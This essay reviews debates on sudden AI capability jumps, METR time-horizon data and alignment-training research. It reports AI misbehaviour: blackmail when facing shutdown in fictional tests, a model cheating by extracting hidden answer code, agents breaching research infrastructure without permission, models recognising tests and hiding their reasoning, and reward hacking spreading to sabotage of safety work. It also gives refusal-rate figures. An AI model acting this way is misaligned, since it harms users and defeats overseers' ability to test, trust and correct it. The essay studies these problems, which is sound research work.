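According to one published reply, Pope's account of evolutionary history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, young animals imitate adults, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which suggests a large capacity for copying. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and monkeys already had this capacity, it is odd that they used it so little.

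The reply offers other explanations. Culture may be a second process of selection, in which ideas vary and spread across many brains, and through which people happened to discover fire, symbolic language and the division of labour. Or our ancestors may have had plenty of capacity to pass on what they learned but lacked one particular discovery, in which case the jump could have been very abrupt. Human children absorb far more than young chimpanzees, but this could be a result of culture, after some ten thousand generations of living with it, rather than its cause.

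A commenter defended the core of Pope's account, arguing that animals' improvements do not build on one another. A beaver's dam doesn't last for many generations, and imitation conveys how to do something but not why it works. The calculation above supports this defence, because a species that passes on 10% of its knowledge gains almost nothing. Pope's account only requires that animals transmitted too little for knowledge to accumulate, which is easier to believe than that they transmitted nothing.

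Another reader, commenting on Pope's essay, asked why there was a second jump when people took up farming, long after culture began. Better retention might explain this jump too. In the table, raising retention from 90% to 99% multiplies the limit by ten, so large settled populations may have gained a lot by forgetting slightly less. But this is a guess, and an explanation that can be made to fit every jump in human history is hard to test using that history.

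The same published reply makes a point about AI that seems more damaging. In 2023, if a user explained something new to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, the model retained none of it. Models keep what they learn in training, but they may also learn a great deal in use that is lost when the conversation ends. If so, AI development has some waste of the kind that Pope attributes to animal life, although nobody has shown that it is nearly as large.

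### Does explaining a case remove it as evidence?

According to a second reply, also from 2023, Pope's reasoning is flawed even if his history is right. Past cases rarely share every cause with a new one, so his standard would rule out most arguments from history. The reply also includes a thought experiment. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, with people consciously pursuing genetic fitness throughout, most of us would find that reassuring about AI, so what really happened should make us at least a little more worried.

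This seems right, but how much more worried we should be depends on how sure we are of Pope's explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a sudden jump in AI is 10% if his explanation is complete and 30% if the human jump had some more general cause. Someone who is 80% sure of the explanation should then estimate the probability at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Human history raises the estimate by four percentage points, which is more than Pope allows but much less than Soares's argument requires.

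The reply is more convincing about the two routes to fast progress. AI systems that do AI research and produce training data for their successors closely resemble people who write textbooks and teach their children. If many copies of a system could do a researcher's job at computer speed, research might go many times faster. Pope's essay had already partly answered this by saying that no comparable reserve is waiting to be released. But a jump far smaller than the human one could still be too fast for people to supervise. The reply also argues that experiments on today's systems are unlikely to reveal the behavior of much more capable ones, which is the point in dispute.

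### The record of progress to late 2026

AI has changed a great deal since 2022, so there is now some evidence on how fast its abilities grow. The most widely used measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

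In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* compared doubling times for different periods and found that progress was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

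| Period | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate, as of August 2025 | About 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Faisal also reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. If a work week means a horizon of 40 hours, that is about 5.3 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.8 months, although the tasks changed in between. Growth has been extremely fast and has accelerated, but it does not look like one sudden jump. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from earlier in 2026, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computation, but it had not slowed by November.

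The measurements are too noisy to rule out a small jump. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the best time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Cotra (2026) had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March called that much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible with almost no change or a very large one.

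The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the doubling times with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and they changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon can go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon can therefore rise suddenly without a sudden rise in ability.

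Cheating complicates the measurement further. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected these attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating shows that ability and good behaviour need not improve together, but it is not the collapse that Soares predicted. He said that good answers to moral questions would not count against his view, and that sceptics would probably stay unconvinced until it was too late. The record is therefore a much better test of his claim about speed than of his claim about behaviour.

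There is more direct evidence on AI systems that do AI research, one of the routes Pope allowed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

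Observers disagree about the shape of this rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single step up with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, with no other change of pace, but says the unreleased models point to a general acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks both happened, with a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. Either way, a doubling of speed is far smaller than the 100,000-fold difference Pope estimated for culture, though it may be an early stage of a self-reinforcing process.

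Soares predicted mastery of many fields, but most of this progress is on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. So far, ability has not suddenly spread from coding to everything else.

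### Learning that passes between systems

A time horizon measures how well an agent does on separate tasks. It does not measure whether agents build on what other agents have learned, which mattered most in Pope's account of human history. Pope holds that our ancestors' abilities rose smoothly as their brains grew, and that this made little difference until culture arrived. Testing those ancestors one at a time would have produced a smooth curve with no sign of the coming jump, so a smooth curve for AI agents can't rule out a similar jump.

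Agents have already begun to use one another's discoveries. dprkay links to an OpenAI report on a breach of 19 July 2026, in which agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used their peers' work to get into the company's research infrastructure without permission. Sharing becomes much more important if discoveries accumulate. Researchers could test whether they do by giving each new group of identical agents the previous group's notes, and comparing these groups with others that start without notes. If the tenth group did hardly better than the second, the notes would be like the 10% share in the table. If the groups kept improving, tests of a single agent would badly underestimate what the population could do.

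## What can be predicted and controlled

Predictions about a trained system can start from its specification, from the pressures that shaped it, or from tests of the finished product. Every method misses something, as tests of single agents do, and what it misses depends on where it starts.

### Specifications, pressures and tests

Developers write specifications of how they want a system to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A specification is a fair guide to behavior in ordinary use, because developers train and correct the model with it in mind, but it does not show where training fell short. Anthropic did not want its models to blackmail anyone, yet Claude 4 models did so in a fictional test when they faced shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations,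 which gave the models little practice in applying the same principles when they acted on their own with software tools.

Researchers can instead reason from what training strengthened, as the behavioral selection model does. This reasoning applies to situations nobody has tested and can help find the cause of a fault. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or neither might have taught the model what to do, so that it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. A model's behaviour improved when the team gave it more reinforcement learning, so they concluded that rewards were not to blame. But that run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is better evidence against the first explanation than against the second.

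By reasoning from pressures, we can usually predict the direction of an effect but not its size. We would expect some reward-seeking in Olmo 3 as well as in o3, but vigji did not find it in Olmo 3. Apollo Research hopes that measuring the pressures will help settle such disputes, which still rely mostly on qualitative arguments.

Tests show what a particular system does, whatever its developers intended, but the system may behave differently outside them. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests because it recognised the tests and behaved much better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, before the model's release, an Anthropic team altered its internal activity to counteract this awareness.

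Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't. Testers would measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure, and more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. Knowing how a model was trained can help testers judge whether to trust a low score. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas much like those in its blackmail test, which was a reason to distrust a score near zero even before anyone examined the model's internals.

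### Rewarding good traits

If varied training favours habits that earn reward in many settings, developers can try to make honesty and caution such habits. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (June 2026), reports OpenAI's attempt to do this. The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model then wrote conversations that test these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for grading the answers. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a software update while most of the robots are working. The criteria favour the least risky plan that would work, such as trying the update on a few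 idle robots, with a way to undo it.

The team replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations. The baseline model had the same starting point and amount of computation but trained only on the standard mix. Further runs varied the contents of the 5%.

| Contents of the 5% | Tests | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial traits in all domains | 53 tests of alignment, safety and health | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average over all 53 |
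| Beneficial traits, without health or science | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those of the main run |
| Beneficial traits in health only | 19 tests outside health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
| The conversations of the main run, with rewards for general helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant gain |

In the main run, 30 of the 53 tests showed a statistically significant gain and three showed a significant loss. The run with rewards for general helpfulness shows that the gains came from what the grader rewarded and not from the subject matter. In the health-only run, rewarding good conduct in medical conversations also raised the model's score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks from 14% to 40%.

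Extra caution accounts for some of the trained model's improvement. It refused 24% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But where neither model refused, the trained one still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The model may also have become better at recognising tests, which is harder to rule out. It beat the baseline on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' data, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Those tests may differ from the others in many ways, so the smaller gain does not prove that the model was behaving well because it was being tested, but it is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

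The good behaviour was also harder to undo. A prompt that steered the model towards bad medical advice cut the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but cut the trained model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that asked for careful advice. The researchers then fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. A model with beneficial-trait training kept far more of its good behaviour outside medicine than one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long run of reinforcement learning might have had this effect.

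OpenAI did not disclose the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own data and tried the method on open models. They trained for 100 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, for a total of 51,200 attempts. The main results held for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but the effects were much weaker in the other two models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

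Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their invented conversations were not good enough to improve these models, or that newer models had less room to improve. In either case, reinforcement learning would have few differences in score to learn from. The method may also depend on starting tendencies that OpenAI's models share, since both successes involved those models.

### Giving examples and reasons

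Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They first tried to correct its failures by training it on similar situations.

| Added training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The model faces a similar dilemma and behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
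| The same, and the model explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little, even though each example showed the model resisting a temptation much like those in the tests. To get examples with better reasons, the researchers told the model that wrote them to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, then deleted these instructions before training on the answers.

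The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Their quality mattered a great deal, since the rate of misbehaviour was 19% when Claude had not rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Sonnet 4.5, a released model, has the same problem. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas.

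The team also tried to change what a model expects of AI systems in general by training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. In a separate test, Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Both findings fit the idea that models under threat partly copy the machines in science fiction, though stories about well-behaved AI might also weaken a trait that came from somewhere else.

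OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging about training on documents during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and later training. OpenAI found that documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in similar settings, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents had described good or bad AI. In Anthropic's experiment, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning and grew. The results may differ because Anthropic's reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness and so reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's trained the model in reasoning. The two teams also used different models and documents, so this is only a guess.

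Removing bad examples from the training data does not reliably remove the trait they seem to teach. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a Gemini model had picked up in supervised fine-tuning, including blackmail and confusion about the date. Much of the cause was the teacher, the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Presumably the remaining examples still carried the traits, and the new answers counteracted them. Engels and Nanda do not yet know what in the examples carries a trait.

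None of this fixes a bad reward. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages it.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Repairing a grader that sometimes rewards cheating can be too expensive or impossible. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instead try to change what the model learns from cheating. They add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, for example by asking for code that works only on the test cases provided. Users' prompts contain no such request. In four settings, this reduced how much of the bad behaviour the model learned, with little loss of the skills the developers wanted.

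Wichers and colleagues found that the most effective requests were those that strongly brought out the bad behaviour before training. The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning may explain this. In a simple softmax policy, training on an example raises the score of its answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. If the model would cheat 2% of the time without the request, the score increase from an example of cheating is proportional to 0.98. If the request raises the probability to 80%, the increase is proportional to only 0.20, and some of it strengthens a habit of cheating when asked.

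The same arithmetic may explain an opposite technique that Kutasov and colleagues mention. They put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers, and training on these examples reduced misbehaviour further. The instruction makes a good answer less likely, so the model learns more from the example.

Inoculation also appears to help in reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models were given text about reward hacks and then trained on tasks they could cheat on. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. A form of inoculation reduced this wider misbehaviour, as the persona selection model would predict.

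The protection from inoculation prompts may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained with them still misbehave under some harmless system prompts. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary prompts could wrongly conclude that the bad behaviour was gone.

### Motives or only actions?

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an Anthropic report from December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Average scores can rise while a model keeps misbehaving in a few kinds of situation, which may explain why this seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published seven months earlier. The incidents that Lindsey's team has investigated include attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover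 up forbidden actions, which have little in common with advising a user about a moral dilemma.

OpenAI's data suggest that a model's score on one alignment test is a poor guide to its scores on others. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between tests was only about 0.11. This is more than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common. But if one character governed everything a model did, the correlation should be higher, because models that scored well on one test would generally score well on the others.

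Puria recommends asking whether a method changes the motives a model starts with, the actions those motives lead to, or how training strengthens the motives. Stories about good AI mostly affect starting motives. Inoculation still rewards the same act but tries to make obedience, rather than reward-seeking, the motive behind it. Puria argues that nobody can yet predict whether this will work. Training might strengthen reward-seeking anyway, but tie it to settings like those where cheating was rewarded.

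Hiding information from a model is similarly unpredictable. Puria would probably remove descriptions of specific tests and training tasks, because a model that has not read about a test is less likely to recognise it. Removing general knowledge about graders is riskier. Current models tend to follow automated graders' rules literally, but seem to pay more attention to what people mean when a person is judging. Puria suggests that a model that could no longer tell the two situations apart might start treating people's requests as literally as a grader's rules, but does not present this as the most likely outcome.

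Beneficial-trait training has a similar problem, because a grader gave the rewards and a model disposed only to please graders could also have earned them. Researchers could test for this with the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3, using some documents in which graders prefer confident answers and users prefer honest ones, and others in which those preferences are reversed. If the model's honesty changed with the graders' described preferences, the training would have produced something closer to reward-seeking than to honesty.

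### Rejecting a finished model

Developers can also refuse to release a model that fails its tests. A pass is stronger evidence that a model is sound when fewer faulty models pass. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are sound and all of them pass, along with a quarter of the 80 faulty ones. Half of the 40 approved models would then be faulty. If only 5% of the faulty candidates passed, one in six approved models would be faulty.

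Repeated selection can also favour whatever passes the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making small, self-copying computer programs copy faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to not copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs.

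Ofria then gave the test environment the same kind of random inputs as the main one. This worked until copying speeds rose again. The programs now randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test. Ofria's procedure had removed the programs that behaved the same way in both environments, and those that remained had no notion of a test and no wish to deceive anyone.

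Repeating a test helps catch behaviour that occurs at random. A program that copies fast half the time would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand tries. Repeating the test doesn't help when a program or language model can reliably distinguish it from real use.

Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training, as Anthropic did with its dilemmas for models after Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The dilemmas still exerted some selection, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and favoured those that led to good scores on them. A good score on the dilemmas is therefore somewhat less convincing than one on a test that didn't influence these choices.

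Testers have also often relied on a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore put more effort into monitoring models' internal activity.

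### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

If developers cannot be sure of giving a system human values, it matters whether safety requires them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that a system with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, breaks the problem into four steps:

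1. Make sure the AI follows instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue, and check this accurately.
2. Make sure it is not faking good behaviour in those situations.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions even where it could go rogue.
4. Make sure its instructions in those dangerous situations rule out going rogue.

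None of these steps requires the AI to care about what people care about. An odd liking for symmetrical tables, for example, would do no harm as long as it never outweighed the AI's instructions in a situation the AI actually encountered.

Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers cannot safely give an AI a real opportunity to seize power to see whether it takes it. They can study comparable changes at lower stakes, such as how behaviour shifts when a model gains new tools. Carlsmith does not regard the four steps as a solution. He thinks the first three need significant scientific progress, and he hopes AI systems will contribute much of it.

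Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, argue that training will give a powerful system strange aims, and that it will obey only while obedience serves them. As the system becomes more capable, it will find better ways to satisfy those aims, as people with a taste for sweetness found sucralose. They expect very few of those ways to leave room for humans, so they do not think adding a habit of following instructions can make alien motives safe.

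Much of this disagreement is about whether a system would value obedience for its own sake or only as a means to something else. A system that obeys only to get deployed has no reason to obey afterward, while one that values following instructions for their own sake still has a reason when it becomes more powerful, although a stronger aim could outweigh it. Both kinds would follow instructions in tests, so current experiments cannot show which kind training will produce when systems are much more capable.

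Human-like motives could still make a system easier to predict, because people have long experience of how human characters respond to new circumstances and almost none with alien characters. Some of that experience is discouraging, since many people with ordinary human motives have abused power when they got it. Anthropic's training material included about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations, in which the main character sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm. The researchers hoped this character would carry over to new situations as a healthy human personality might. Adding the stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, though the team does not know whether stories about kind AI in general would have worked as well.
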